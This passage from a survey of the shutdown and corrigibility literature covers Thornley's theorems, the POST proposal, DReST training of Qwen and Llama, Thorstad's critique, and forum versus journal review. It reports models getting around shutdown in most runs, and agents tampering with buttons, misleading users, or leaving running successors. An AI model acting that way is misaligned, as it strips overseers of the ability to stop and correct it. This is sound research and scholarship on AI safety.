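The reasoning resembles the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes an agent worse off in expectation. Neth points out that Good assumes an agent that maximises expected utility. Under some rival theories, agents give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and so to the danger that evidence will mislead them. Such agents sometimes refuse free information, so Rob might prefer not to hear Alice's answer. Agents without precise probabilities can also refuse it. Designers might want either kind of agent, because many people are cautious in these ways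 themselves.

Good also assumes that the agent is certain it will update its probabilities correctly. Exact updating can require an impractical amount of computation, and a sensible agent would know that it might malfunction. Neth argues that if the agent has any doubt that it will update correctly, there is some situation in which it is rational for it to refuse information. This shows that exceptions exist, but not that they are common or involve off switches.

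His third argument needs no unusual decision theory. Rob may mishear Alice, or she may be lying or deceiving herself. Suppose that Rob is 90% sure she will like the hotel, as before, and that her answer is wrong with probability *e*:

- Book without asking: 40
- Ask and obey: 0.9 × (1 − *e*) × 45 + 0.1 × *e* × (−5) = 40.5 − 41*e*

Asking is worse once the error rate *e* is above about 1.2%. For any error rate above zero, Rob will book without asking if confident enough.

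Rob still has no reason to avoid Alice's answer, since it could listen and then ignore her. If *e* is 2%, booking is worth about 2.8 on average even after she refuses, so Rob would book anyway. Neth concludes that valuing information is different from deferring, a difference that doesn't show up in the original game because Alice's answer there is always right.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already shown that human error can remove the robot's incentive to defer, and Carey had shown that the robot's own errors can too. Neth adds that these failures undermine the purpose of the game. Russell's group wanted to avoid having to write down human preferences correctly, but if the human's answers can mislead, the robot's behaviour depends on its starting probabilities, which may be just as hard to get right. With bad starting probabilities, the robot might not ask anyone before carrying out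 a climate plan that permanently turns the sky orange.

Five of the article's footnotes thank an anonymous referee for a specific point, which is unusually direct evidence of what referees contributed. One referee objected that Rob should not always defer if Alice's answers are unreliable. Neth agreed that ignoring her can be rational from Rob's point of view, but replied that this is not very reassuring if Rob's starting beliefs are strange. A referee also asked whether failures would be rare enough to ignore. Neth answered that a single failure could be irreversible and that people often misreport what they want. He does not estimate how often an AI would refuse to defer, so his argument shows that the method can fail but not that it usually does.

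### What had become exact by 2025

The original idea of corrigibility was much broader than either mathematical model. It began to narrow in the 2015 paper itself, whose five requirements for the shutdown button don't include repairing safety measures.

| Part of the 2015 definition | What these papers made exact | What they left in words |
|---|---|---|
| Accept shutdown and correction | When an agent gains or loses by allowing shutdown | What a safe shutdown involves, and how an agent should accept other changes |
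| Do not manipulate or deceive | Paying a cost to change the chance of a press | Manipulation in general |
| Repair safety measures | Nothing | The whole requirement |
| Keep successors correctable | A proof that the 2015 correction fails to ensure this | How much an agent should spend on it |

Soares and colleagues had also wanted a system that "somehow understands that it may be flawed". The off-switch game formalizes part of this idea, since the robot knows that it may be wrong about what people want. But the robot does not doubt its starting probabilities or its way of learning, which is where Carey, Neth and the Arbital page locate the danger.

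*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) found that researchers had made "little progress" since the 2015 list on goals that are both useful and corrigible. In January 2026, Nayebi still used that list's five requirements as the definition of corrigibility. Thornley had already proved three theorems about a shorter list of requirements in *The shutdown problem* (2024), also in *Philosophical Studies*.

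## The shutdown problem in philosophy, 2023–2026

Thornley's theorems began as part of his entry for a competition, the AI Alignment Awards, when he was a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. In 2023 he posted an updated version of the first half of the entry on LessWrong, and *Philosophical Studies* accepted the paper in April 2024. Even on the forum, he wrote mainly for academic philosophers, hoping to interest them in the problem.

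Decision theorists usually study how people choose or how they ought to choose. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley suggests a further branch, "constructive decision theory", which asks how we want artificial agents to choose and how to build agents that choose that way. His main example is an agent with a shutdown button that must meet three requirements:

1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
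2. It does not try to prevent a press or to bring one about.
3. Apart from this, it pursues its goals competently.

The shutdown problem is hard because the agent must also be competent. A machine that does nothing never interferes with its shutdown button, but if the only safe agents are useless, some developers may build unsafe ones instead.

Soares and colleagues proved in 2015 that expected utility maximisers often have an incentive to interfere with the shutdown button. Thornley's theorems cover a wider class of agents and identify conditions under which they will act on that incentive.

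### From preferring to carry on to resisting shutdown

Thornley uses "trajectory" to mean a complete sequence of an agent's situations and actions, or roughly the agent's life. An agent that is unsure what an act will lead to faces a lottery over trajectories, with probabilities based on its beliefs.

His First Theorem is about an agent that can influence the button just before people decide whether to press it. It has three options, to which we can attach some illustrative numbers:

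| Act | Probability of a press |
|---|---|
| Prevent: try to stop people pressing the button | 10% |
| Leave: do nothing to the button | 50% |
| Cause: try to get the button pressed | 90% |

Only the order of the probabilities matters. The acts must differ in nothing except the chance of a press, so interfering with the button costs the agent nothing. The theorem has six conditions:

- **Option Set Independence:** how the agent ranks two lotteries does not depend on what else it could choose.
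- **Transitivity:** it satisfies the expected utility axiom of that name.
- **Backward Induction:** it predicts what it would do at the next step and uses this to evaluate its present acts.
- **Better Chances:** it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y.
- **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation:** it doesn't care, in itself, whether it has tampered with the button.
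- **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries:** it doesn't care about moving probability between prizes that it ranks equally.

Such an agent reliably chooses Prevent if it prefers what will happen without a press to what will happen after one, and Cause if it has the opposite preference.

To prove this, Thornley shows that all three acts have the same two possible outcomes, carrying on and shutting down. The acts change only the odds, and the agent doesn't mind tampering. In the example, the agent's chance of carrying on is 90% with Prevent, 50% with Leave and 10% with Cause. By Better Chances, an agent that prefers to carry on chooses Prevent.

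The theorem's conclusion is close to common sense. The theorem is useful mainly because it lists every assumption behind that conclusion, and a safe agent would have to violate at least one of them.

### Why exact ties are rare

The First Theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button. Thornley's Second Theorem makes such a lack of preference unlikely for agents that satisfy Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. By Completeness, if such an agent has no preference between X and Y, it must rank them exactly equal. By Transitivity, anything it prefers to X it must then also prefer to Y, and anything it likes less than X it must also like less than Y.

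Thornley illustrates this with an agent whose job is to discover facts. The agent may have a short life or a long one, and may discover between zero and five facts in either. To be useful, it should prefer discovering more facts to fewer when comparing lives of the same length.

Suppose an agent ranks three facts in a short life equally with two in a long one. It must then prefer four facts in a short life to two in a long one, and three in a long life to three in a short one. Each short life can tie with at most one long life. Six short lives and six long ones make 36 pairs, so at most six are ties, and the agent has a preference in at least 30. In any of those 30, changing the chance that the shutdown button is pressed could get the agent something it prefers.

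Real agents will not have such tidy preferences. Thornley argues more generally that, to do its job, an agent needs many preferences between lives of the same length, and that an agent with these preferences must also have many preferences between lives of different lengths.

### What a patient agent will pay

The First Theorem assumes that tampering takes no time or computing power. A real agent would have to spend both, and might decide against it. The Third Theorem addresses this possibility. It again assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness, and uses a number to represent how well the agent achieves its goals at each step. The agent must care only about these numbers and about when, if ever, someone presses the button. It must also be patient, meaning that it will sometimes accept less now to get more later.

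Let *T* be a life in which the agent carries on, and let *S* be the same life up to some point, at which someone presses the button. The agent's patience gives it two preferences:

- It prefers *T*⁺ to *T*, where *T*⁺ has *e* less early on and *ke* more after that point.
- It prefers *T* to *T*⁻, where *T*⁻ has *e* more early on and *le* less after that point.

Completeness requires the agent to rank *T* at least as high as *S*, or *S* at least as high as *T*. If it ranks *T* at least as high, it prefers *T*⁺ to *S*, so it will give up *e* early on to avoid shutdown. If it ranks *S* at least as high, it prefers *S* to *T*⁻, so it will give up *e* early on to be shut down. A more patient agent needs smaller values of *k* and *l*, so it will give up more for the same later gain or loss.

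Suppose, for example, that the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and does not mind whether it shuts down before or after a step in which it discovers nothing. It then prefers discovering no facts at the first step and 101 at the second to discovering 50 facts and shutting down immediately afterward. To prevent the shutdown, it would spend all the resources it could have used to discover those 50 facts.

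### Looking for a condition to give up

For each condition, Thornley asks whether developers could train a useful agent to violate it and whether the violation would make the agent safe. He finds no condition for which both answers are clearly yes.

| Condition to give up | Thornley's assessment in the article |
|---|---|
| Backward Induction | An agent that can't think one step ahead would hardly be useful |
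| Better Chances | Even minimally sensible choices under uncertainty seem to require it |
| Transitivity | Training might manage it, but it is hard to see how it would help |
| Option Set Independence | Armstrong's correction does this and shows some promise, but has the faults found in 2015 |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | At most part of a solution |
| Patience | Any impatience makes the agent less useful, and any patience makes it less safe |
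| Completeness | Work in progress |

Armstrong's correction violates Option Set Independence because it adjusts the value of shutdown to match the best alternative. Suppose an agent can either shut down or carry on and get a value of 1. The correction sets the value of shutdown to 1 as well, so the agent is indifferent. If the agent could also carry on and get 2, the correction would raise the value of shutdown to 2, and the agent would prefer shutdown to getting 1.

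The most obvious solution is to train agents to dislike tampering with the button. Thornley doubts that developers could tell whether the training had worked. An agent punished until it stopped blocking people's path to the button might have learned to avoid only the methods that came up in training. It could still mislead people, build a decoy button or get other agents to help. Its dislike of tampering might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity.

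### From "show" to "suggest"

The abstract of *The shutdown problem* became more cautious between versions. The paper's listing on PhilArchive, an online archive for philosophy papers, dates from October 2023. In the abstract there, the theorems "show" that agents meeting the conditions will often try to influence the button, and a separate sentence adds that more patient agents will give up more to do so. The published abstract replaces "show" with "suggest" and omits the sentence about patience.

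Both changes came before publication. A March 2024 preprint of *The shutdown problem* already has "suggest" and no sentence on patience in its abstract, and so does a manuscript marked as forthcoming. The journal accepted the paper on 8 April. Its referees may have commented before March, but Thornley thanks two anonymous reviewers only in general terms, so nothing shows that they prompted either change. The forum post can't show whether they did, because Thornley has edited it since 2023. It now also says "suggest" and has a note that the paper was once called "The Shutdown Problem: Three Theorems".

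"Suggest" is the more accurate word because Thornley proved only what follows if an agent meets his conditions. The claim that agents will *often* try to influence the button depends on further judgements about how many preferences a useful agent needs and how often it can act on them.

The claim about patience was cut only from the abstract. The article's introduction and conclusion still describe a "worrying" trade-off between patience and safety, so Thornley did not abandon the claim. The conditions of the First Theorem are also the same in the forum post and the article. One footnote, on shutting down agents that serve our old wishes and replacing them with new agents, is slightly firmer in the article. The preprint says that this "may" raise ethical issues, and the article says that it does.

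Forum readers were less impressed by the theorems than the journal was. One said that the result about ties was well known and its presentation hard to follow, and thought the theorem on patience added little to a simple argument in words. Thornley replied that the detail was useful because thinking about these results had first led him to consider incomplete preferences. The reader answered that in that case the work had served its purpose.

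### Preferences between lives of the same length

Thornley set out his solution in a long 2024 post, also called *The shutdown problem*, with the subtitle "Incomplete Preferences as a Solution". He later renamed the idea because he thought "Incomplete Preferences Proposal" was too long and easy to make bad jokes about. The current version is in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025). POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. A POST agent has preferences between many pairs of lives of the same length, but never between lives of different lengths.

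Here, an agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X when offered the two, and it lacks a preference if it picks at random. Suppose a POST agent cares only about making paperclips and is choosing between two possible lives. If both last two steps, it always picks the one with more paperclips. If one lasts two steps and the other three, it picks at random, even if the longer life has a billion more paperclips.

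POST goes further than ordinary incomplete preferences. Thornley may have no preference between pistachio ice cream and mint, but if the shop adds raisins to the mint, he will choose pistachio. A POST agent never prefers one life to another of a different length, however much either is improved or worsened.

Thornley offers the proposal as a third line of defence, after training agents always to do what people want and training them never to resist shutdown. Both of those targets depend on complicated human preferences. For example, avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resistance, but avoiding it by doing good work does not. How long an agent runs before shutdown is much simpler, so training may be more likely to get it right, though the agent's other goals could still be bad.

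Thornley argues that a POST agent need not choose at random whether to resist shutdown, because capable agents never choose between lives of known length. They choose between lotteries that give every length some probability, since an agent that gave a length zero probability could never revise that estimate, whatever the evidence. Two lotteries that include all the same lengths count as "same-length", and the agent can have preferences between them.

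He then argues that a competent agent will not pay to shift probability between things it has no preference between. If a shop picks your free ice cream by spinning a wheel, and you have no preference among the flavours, you will not bribe the owner to bias the wheel. For a POST agent, this means never paying to change how long it is likely to live. Thornley calls this neutrality, and shows how it works with a paperclip maximiser that people want to shut down:

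| | One-step life | Two-step life |
|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% chance, 1 paperclip | 10% chance, 3 paperclips |
| Resist shutdown | 10% chance, 0 paperclips | 90% chance, 2 paperclips |

Resisting costs one paperclip but makes the longer life much more likely. An ordinary maximiser compares the averages:

- Allow: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2
- Resist: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8

It resists shutdown, but a neutral agent allows shutdown because it compares the options separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown gives the neutral agent 1 paperclip instead of 0 in a one-step life, and 3 instead of 2 in a two-step life.

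For most agents this would be bad reasoning. The philosopher James Joyce imagined a shady character who asks for $10 to protect your car. You would rather not have paid whether or not your windscreen gets smashed, but you should still pay because paying makes that less likely. Thornley answers that you prefer a whole windscreen to a broken one, whereas a POST agent does not prefer a longer life to a shorter one.

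The guarantee depends on Thornley's assumption that, for every way the agent could resist shutdown, some way of allowing it is at least as good for every length of time the agent might run, and better for at least one. If disabling the button also sped up paperclip production, the agent might disable it for that reason, even with no preference about how long it runs. The assumption is plausible for most ways of resisting, but designers would have to check it.

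### Petersen, Wentworth and the meaning of "off"

One worry about agents with incomplete preferences is that they are vulnerable to money pumps, which Petersen's theorems addressed. Thornley adds that resolute choice would also avoid money pumps, and that an engineer needs to know only that resolute choice is possible, not that it is rational. He also reports that Petersen has another, unpublished way to get neutrality. In it, lives are sorted into classes whose members the agent can compare, and the agent prefers one lottery to another if it is at least as good within every class and better within one.

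Petersen also discussed the problem at length with Wentworth, one of the forum writers he had answered with his theorems. Wentworth wrote up part of the exchange in *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*. In Wentworth's version of the problem, an AI pursues one goal until the button is pressed and another afterward. The second goal would presumably include shutting down its tools and any other agents it has made.

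In Thornley's model, pressing the shutdown button stops the agent, and nothing it has built has any effect afterwards. But a real AI might have started other programs that keep running. Another forum reader made a similar point about the theorems, noting that shutting down the main agent does not automatically end the influence of agents it has created.

This issue also came up in the comments on the longer 2024 version of *The shutdown problem*, where one critic considered a paperclip-making AI that builds a successor. A defender might hope that the AI would build it openly, because the AI plans for the case in which nobody shuts anything down. The critic thought this relied on very unlikely situations in which humanity commits itself to a particular course, and argued that if designers could make an AI care about such situations, they could solve AI safety more simply.

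### Training agents to be neutral

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) tested the proposal by training simple agents in gridworlds, small games played on a grid of squares, with a reward scheme called DReST. The agent plays several rounds, choosing how long each one lasts, and gets less reward for repeating a length. It cannot see or remember its earlier choices, so it can't simply alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to choose a length at random and then do as well as it can within that length. The agents learned to do both. The refereed version appeared in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in 2025.

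Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural networks that learn from rewards and to language models. In the gridworlds, an agent collects coins and can step on a button that makes the game longer. The researchers score it in two ways. If *P*(*l*) is the probability that its game has length *l*, then

- Neutrality = −Σ *P*(*l*) log₂ *P*(*l*)
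- Usefulness = Σ *P*(*l*) × (average coins collected at length *l* ÷ the most it could average at length *l*)

When an agent can choose between two game lengths, its neutrality is 1 if it picks each half the time, about 0.47 if it picks the longer one 90% of the time, and 0 if it always picks the same one.

The forum summary of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that the neural networks trained with DReST scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than networks trained with an ordinary reward, depending on the learning algorithm. The language models came close to the maximum. The researchers then tested the language models, versions of Qwen and Llama, in a situation unlike their training, where they could pay a cost to influence when shutdown happened:

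| | Qwen, without DReST | Qwen, with DReST | Llama, without DReST | Llama, with DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing it was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

This is good evidence that the training carries over to some new situations. But a fully neutral agent would never give anything up to influence shutdown, and these models still did so with a probability of 23% to 30% on average. An agent that makes thousands of such choices would need a much lower probability. The researchers call the evidence early.

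### The price of neutrality

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) mainly objects that POST agents give up too much. He compares them to someone who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off if he hasn't paid his taxes. The tax-dodger ignores that not paying makes jail more likely, just as a neutral agent ignores the good it could do by lasting longer.

The two scores hide this loss. Suppose a short game has one coin to collect and a long game has ten:

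| | Always plays the long game | Plays each length half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average coins | 10 | 5.5 |
| Usefulness | 1 | 1 |
| Neutrality | 0 | 1 |

Both agents receive the maximum usefulness score because each collects every coin available in the time it has. Yet the neutral agent collects little more than half as many coins as the other agent, and the number it misses grows without limit as the long game offers more coins. Thorstad says that Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness.

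Thornley expects that capable agents will be uncertain how long they will run whichever option they choose, so they would not choose at random how long to work. But a neutral agent would still refuse to give up even a little of its work to avoid an accident that would shut it down permanently. Whether this drawback is acceptable depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown if they are not trained to be neutral.

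Thorstad thinks we can learn little about this from the First Theorem. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep working until someone asks it to stop. The request gives it new information, since people who urgently want to shut it down may have noticed a danger. This is the reasoning behind the off-switch game. An agent that cares about people's wishes may also dislike tampering with the shutdown button after a request, and would then violate one of the theorem's conditions.

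Thornley had argued that developers could not be sure of instilling such an aversion. Thorstad replies that they need to train the aversion separately only if the agent would otherwise ignore an urgent warning of catastrophe. It is hard to make an agent that always does what we want, but he thinks this falls far short of showing that we would get one that cares so little about us. He accepts the mathematics of the theorem but disagrees with Thornley about what kind of agent training will produce.

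Experiments have so far been of limited help. As Thorstad recounts, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three, all released in 2025, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else lowered its rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting when the instructions explained how to comply.

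Thorstad points out that nothing harmful depended on the outcome, and that most of the thirteen models caused few problems. The results fit his view that clear requests usually work, but they also fit Thornley's worry that it is hard to predict which instruction will be enough for which model. Researchers are still developing such tests. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which presents a method for evaluating how agents respond to shutdown, cites both Thornley's journal article and his work on POST.

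Other researchers have tried to combine the two approaches. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) starts from Thornley's three requirements but treats shutdown as a special case of an assistance game, the same kind of model as the off-switch game. The robot can block its own shutdown or cause it, and the aim is to make blocking shutdown the worse choice whenever the human wants the robot off. Non-Archimedean utilities let some things outweigh any amount of others, which violates the continuity axiom.

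### An AI that wants to be shut down

Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson made nearly the opposite proposal in "Shutdown-Seeking AI", which also appeared both on the Alignment Forum and in *Philosophical Studies*. They suggest building AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. People would get useful work from it by making shutdown depend on finishing a task. Such an AI would have no reason to preserve itself indefinitely, and if it became dangerously capable, it would probably use its new abilities to switch itself off. This would warn its developers of the danger without doing much harm.

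The main objection, which goes back to the 2015 paper on corrigibility, is that an AI that wants people to press the shutdown button may do something alarming to make them press it. Suppose the AI values shutdown at 1 and everything else at 0. It will start a fire rather than finish its work if it expects its operators to shut it down 99% of the time after a fire and 90% of the time after it finishes its work.

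Goldstein and Robinson think designers can overcome this problem. In the example, they would have to make honest work a surer route to shutdown than causing trouble. That seems feasible for a short task under close supervision, but harder for an agent with many ways to frighten people. The AI would also need to know what counts as itself, or it might switch off one copy and leave others running.

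A shutdown-seeking AI deliberately breaks Thornley's rule against trying to get the shutdown button pressed. Thornley thinks such agents are unlikely to be of much use, though he notes that Goldstein and Robinson disagree. Thorstad leaves the rule out of his definition because he sees nothing wrong with an agent encouraging shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

### What the narrower problem leaves out

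Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that helps its makers correct it, while Thornley requires only that an agent not resist shutdown. He acknowledges in both *The shutdown problem* and the POST paper that corrigibility involves more than this.

Accepting modification may be the least necessary of the parts he leaves out. *The shutdown problem* points out that people who can reliably shut an agent down can replace it with one that serves their current wishes. The three requirements still forbid deception, but only when it affects the button. An agent could meet all three and still lie to its users about its work, as long as lying did not count as incompetence.

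Repairing safety measures is a harder case, because neutrality can work against it. Suppose a paperclip-making POST agent notices that its shutdown button has broken. Mending it would take time away from making paperclips and make an early shutdown more likely. A neutral agent won't make that sacrifice to change how long it is likely to live, just as it won't break a working button if doing so requires any sacrifice. It would mend the button only if its other goals gave it a reason, such as wanting to do what its users ask, and the proposal was meant to avoid relying on those goals.

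The narrower problem is still an improvement in one respect, because philosophers can say exactly which conditions lead to trouble and engineers can measure whether training changes an agent's behaviour. Nobody has yet done the same for an agent that notices a fault in itself and helps people fix it.

Anthropic has adopted a related idea, though philosophers have not settled these questions. In January 2026 it published a constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. Under this constitution, the models should generally prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight, even over their other ethical aims. Anthropic's reason is that current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. This priority covers much more than a shutdown button, and it relies on the kind of trained aversion that Thornley thought developers could not yet verify.

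## How forums and journals select and correct claims

Six of the articles on instrumental convergence, coherence and shutdown appeared in July 2025 in a special issue of Philosophical Studies on AI safety. The Dutch national library's catalogue lists 22 articles in the issue. The guest editors were Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, a philosopher at Rutgers University–Newark, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. Many contributors had close ties to the center, so the issue is a poor test of how journals treat ideas from outsiders.

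### The fellowship behind the special issue

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety hosted a dozen philosophers for seven months to work on AI safety. Its *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* page credits them with eighteen papers and lists the special issue among the programme's results. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, recommended $1,433,000 for the fellowship, a workshop and prizes, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* page.

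Nine of the issue's 22 first authors had been fellows, including four of the six whose articles were on ideas from the forums. Kirk-Giannini, also a former fellow, wrote the opening article, *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), with Jacqueline Harding, one of the nine. They argue that researchers should judge every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, without drawing arbitrary lines between kinds of harm. None of the 22 titles mentions functional decision theory (FDT).

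The connections extend beyond the fellows. Ben Levinstein, the co-author of "Cheating Death in Damascus", was not a fellow, but in *Still no lie detector for language models* he and Herrmann thank the center for comments and for the use of its computers. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, a research centre for philosophers and economists, employed Thornley after his fellowship, and its former director, Hilary Greaves, was a guest speaker on the programme. The institute also hosts *What power seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier paper by Thorstad, one of the issue's critics of AI risk arguments.

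Fellows posted drafts on the forums for comments, in a series called *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*. At least six of the 22 articles appeared on a forum first, five of them by fellows. Levinstein and Herrmann posted a short version of the sixth, called *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*. Two of the fellows' articles are about questions of value. D'Alessandro (2023) asked in *Is Deontological AI Safe?* whether an AI that follows moral rules would be safe, and Hong (2024) looked in *Group prioritarianism* for a theory of value on which AI should not replace humanity. The table covers the five articles by fellows.

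| Article by | Forum draft | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
| D’Alessandro | 27 May 2023 | Accepted 25 May 2024 |
| Goldstein and Robinson | 31 May 2023 | Accepted 30 December 2023 |
| Gallow | 14 June 2023 | Online 6 April 2024 |
| Hong | 15 June 2023 | Accepted 26 June 2024 |
| Thornley | October 2023 | Accepted 8 April 2024 |

These gaps of six to twelve months are short, but the fellowship existed to produce research papers, and the call for the special issue closed on 1 November 2023. The fellows used the forum much as other academics use a workshop. We can learn little from their experience about an idea that starts as a blog post by someone with no plans to write an article.

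Forum readers gave the philosophers useful criticism. One told Goldstein and Robinson that earlier writers had already proposed AI that wants to be shut down. They replied that Soares and colleagues had considered such agents only briefly in 2015 before turning to agents that are indifferent to shutdown. Another reader asked Gallow whether his model makes an agent more likely to seek power in a particular case. He described two opposing biases. Power leads to more possible plans, which favours seeking it, but those plans leave more to chance, which counts against seeking it. He said he had "no idea" which would be stronger. A journal referee might have prompted the same admission, but other readers would not have seen it.

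The overlap weakens any comparison between the two venues. A claim that survives on the forum and then in the special issue has not passed two independent checks, because some of the same people wrote, discussed and edited the papers. The acknowledgments in Sharadin's article, for example, list ten other fellows, including Kirk-Giannini. They also list three anonymous referees, so outside review did take place, but no public record shows who made the final decisions on fellows' papers.

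Little evidence suggests that the editors selected papers for agreeing with the forums. Gallow, Sharadin, Bales and Neth all criticise arguments that forum writers had relied on. In *AI safety* (2025), Cappelen and his co-authors argue that, under certain assumptions, some safety measures could make a catastrophe worse. The editors did select papers by subject, and that may have been the more important change, because before 2023 a philosopher with a paper on shutdown buttons had no obvious journal to send it to.

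### How long each idea took

The next table gives the time from the first public version of each main idea to its first refereed paper. It counts only papers in philosophy journals, except for two sets of theorems that were published at computer science conferences.

| Idea | First public version | First refereed paper | Lag | Who carried it over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality | 2003, mailing list | 2012 | 9 years | Bostrom |
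| Coherent extrapolated volition | 2004, website | None of note; a book in 2014 | 10 years to the book | Bostrom |
| Coherence arguments | 2007, technical paper | 2023 | 16 years | Bales, as a critic |
| Pascal's mugging | 2007, blog | 2009 | 21 months | Bostrom |
| Instrumental convergence | 2008, conference talk | 2012 | 4 years | Bostrom |
| Timeless, later functional, decision theory | 2009, forum | 2020 | Almost 11 years | Soares, with Levinstein |
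| Indifference to shutdown | 2010, forum and report | 2024 | About 13 years | Goldstein and Robinson; Thornley |
| Logical induction | 2016, preprint | 2017, conference | About 10 months | Its authors |
| Theorems about power | 2019, forum | 2021, conference | About 2 years | Turner and co-authors |
| Theorems about shutdown | 2023, forum | 2024 | 6 months | Thornley |

Computer scientists accepted some of this work sooner than philosophers did. The paper that introduced corrigibility appeared at an AI workshop in 2015, nine years before philosophers published on the shutdown problem. Part of MIRI's work on decision theory also appeared at a conference in 2015.

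The lag seems to have fallen from years to months, but the table exaggerates the drop. It cannot yet include an idea first posted in 2020 that will take fifteen years to reach a journal. The early ideas also began as rough suggestions, whereas Thornley and the logical induction team had proofs from the start. It is fairer to compare ideas by who wrote the refereed paper. The three ideas whose originators wrote it themselves and had theorems to report took two years or less. The others waited for somebody with academic training to take an interest. Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, did this for four of the ten, so the record depends heavily on him.

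Referees accounted for little of the delay. For decision theory, almost eight of the eleven years had passed before Soares and Levinstein presented their paper at a philosophy workshop in 2017, so referees and editors can account for at most the last three.

### Whether peer review is worth its cost

Philosophers disagree about how well journals check claims. Heesen and Bright (2021), in *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?*, argue that journals should stop reviewing papers before publication. Authors would put work online when they thought it was ready, answer comments in public and post revised versions. Journals would then review this work and choose the best for curated collections. LessWrong's annual review is similar, except that the result doesn't carry a journal's name.

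Their argument compares the two systems on a list of separate effects, judging each by how efficiently scientists would produce knowledge:

| Verdict on abolishing review before publication | Effects |
|---|---|
| Better | Speed of sharing, use of scientists' time, the balance of men's and women's publications, library costs, hiring decisions, editors' power |
| Little or no change | Sorting papers by merit, catching fraud, resistance to fads, ways of earning credit |
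| Too little evidence to say | The assurance that review gives outsiders, and the chance it gives unknown authors |

Heesen and Bright say they don't need to weigh the effects against each other, since none counts clearly against the change. They admit that the effects left blank in their table could later turn out to count against it. The two effects they could not judge matter most for alignment ideas. Policymakers and journalists who cannot assess a proof about shutdown want some assurance that experts have checked it, and an unknown author may get a fairer reading from a referee who does not know who wrote the paper.

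Darrell Rowbottom replied in *Peer review may not be such a bad idea* that Heesen and Bright leave out the downsides of changing systems and some ways that review before publication avoids bias. Anonymity is one example, because once a paper is online under its author's name, reviewers know whose work they are judging.

Neither side thinks peer review is working smoothly. *It takes a village to write a really good paper* (Copeland and Marin 2024) begins with a 2022 blog post that got a lot of attention from philosophers online, and whose title said that peer review seemed to have "given up the ghost". Because referees are scarce and the leading journals accept such a small share of submissions, a sound paper can easily spend years moving from one journal to another. An idea's absence from the journals is therefore weaker evidence against it.

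### What forum votes can and cannot replace

A forum can bring far more readers to a paper than a journal can. *Jury Theorems for Peer Review* (Arvan, Bright and Heesen, 2022) argues that this should make open, crowd-sourced review better at sorting papers by quality. It builds on the work of Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician who showed that if each judge is more likely to be right than wrong, and the judges decide independently, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows.

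Suppose that each reader has a 70% chance of judging a paper correctly:

- Majority of three: 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78%
- Majority of nine: 90%

If each reader has only a 40% chance of being right, for instance because the paper is about a theorem few of them have studied, a majority of nine is right only 27% of the time. Independence is just as important. If each reader is right 70% of the time but eight of the nine copy the first vote, the group is also right only 70% of the time.

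LessWrong only partly meets these conditions. Readers can see a post's score before they vote, popular users' votes count for more, and many users learned the subject from the same few writers. Shared errors can therefore persist, as when forum writers repeated the mistake about the coherence argument's theorems for years.

When Thornley posted the correction in 2023, forum users responded quickly but did not settle the matter. Thornley wrote a year later that nobody had disputed his central point. Yudkowsky had, however, tried to supply the missing theorem in the comments. According to Thornley, Shah accepted the point but thought the mistake was benign, since writers had merely forgotten to add "if an agent has complete and transitive preferences". Thornley thinks the mistake did harm, because researchers who believed the argument had no reason to consider agents with incomplete preferences.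 He regards designing such agents as a promising way to make AI accept shutdown.

The annual review gives the forum a second chance to catch such errors, but only about 4% of the posts from 2024 received a review and a positive vote total. Reviewers also often judge discussions close to their own work. Alexander Turner, who proved the theorems about power, reviewed an old debate on instrumental convergence under his username, TurnTrout. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, he advised against including the debate in the site's selection because he did not think people had "significantly changed their minds" or that it had been very illuminating. He recommended his own formal work as a better way to understand the subject. In a 2024 note he added that a document he had hosted under an old university account was lost, which leaves a gap in the forum's public record.

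### Prizes, grants and a shared culture

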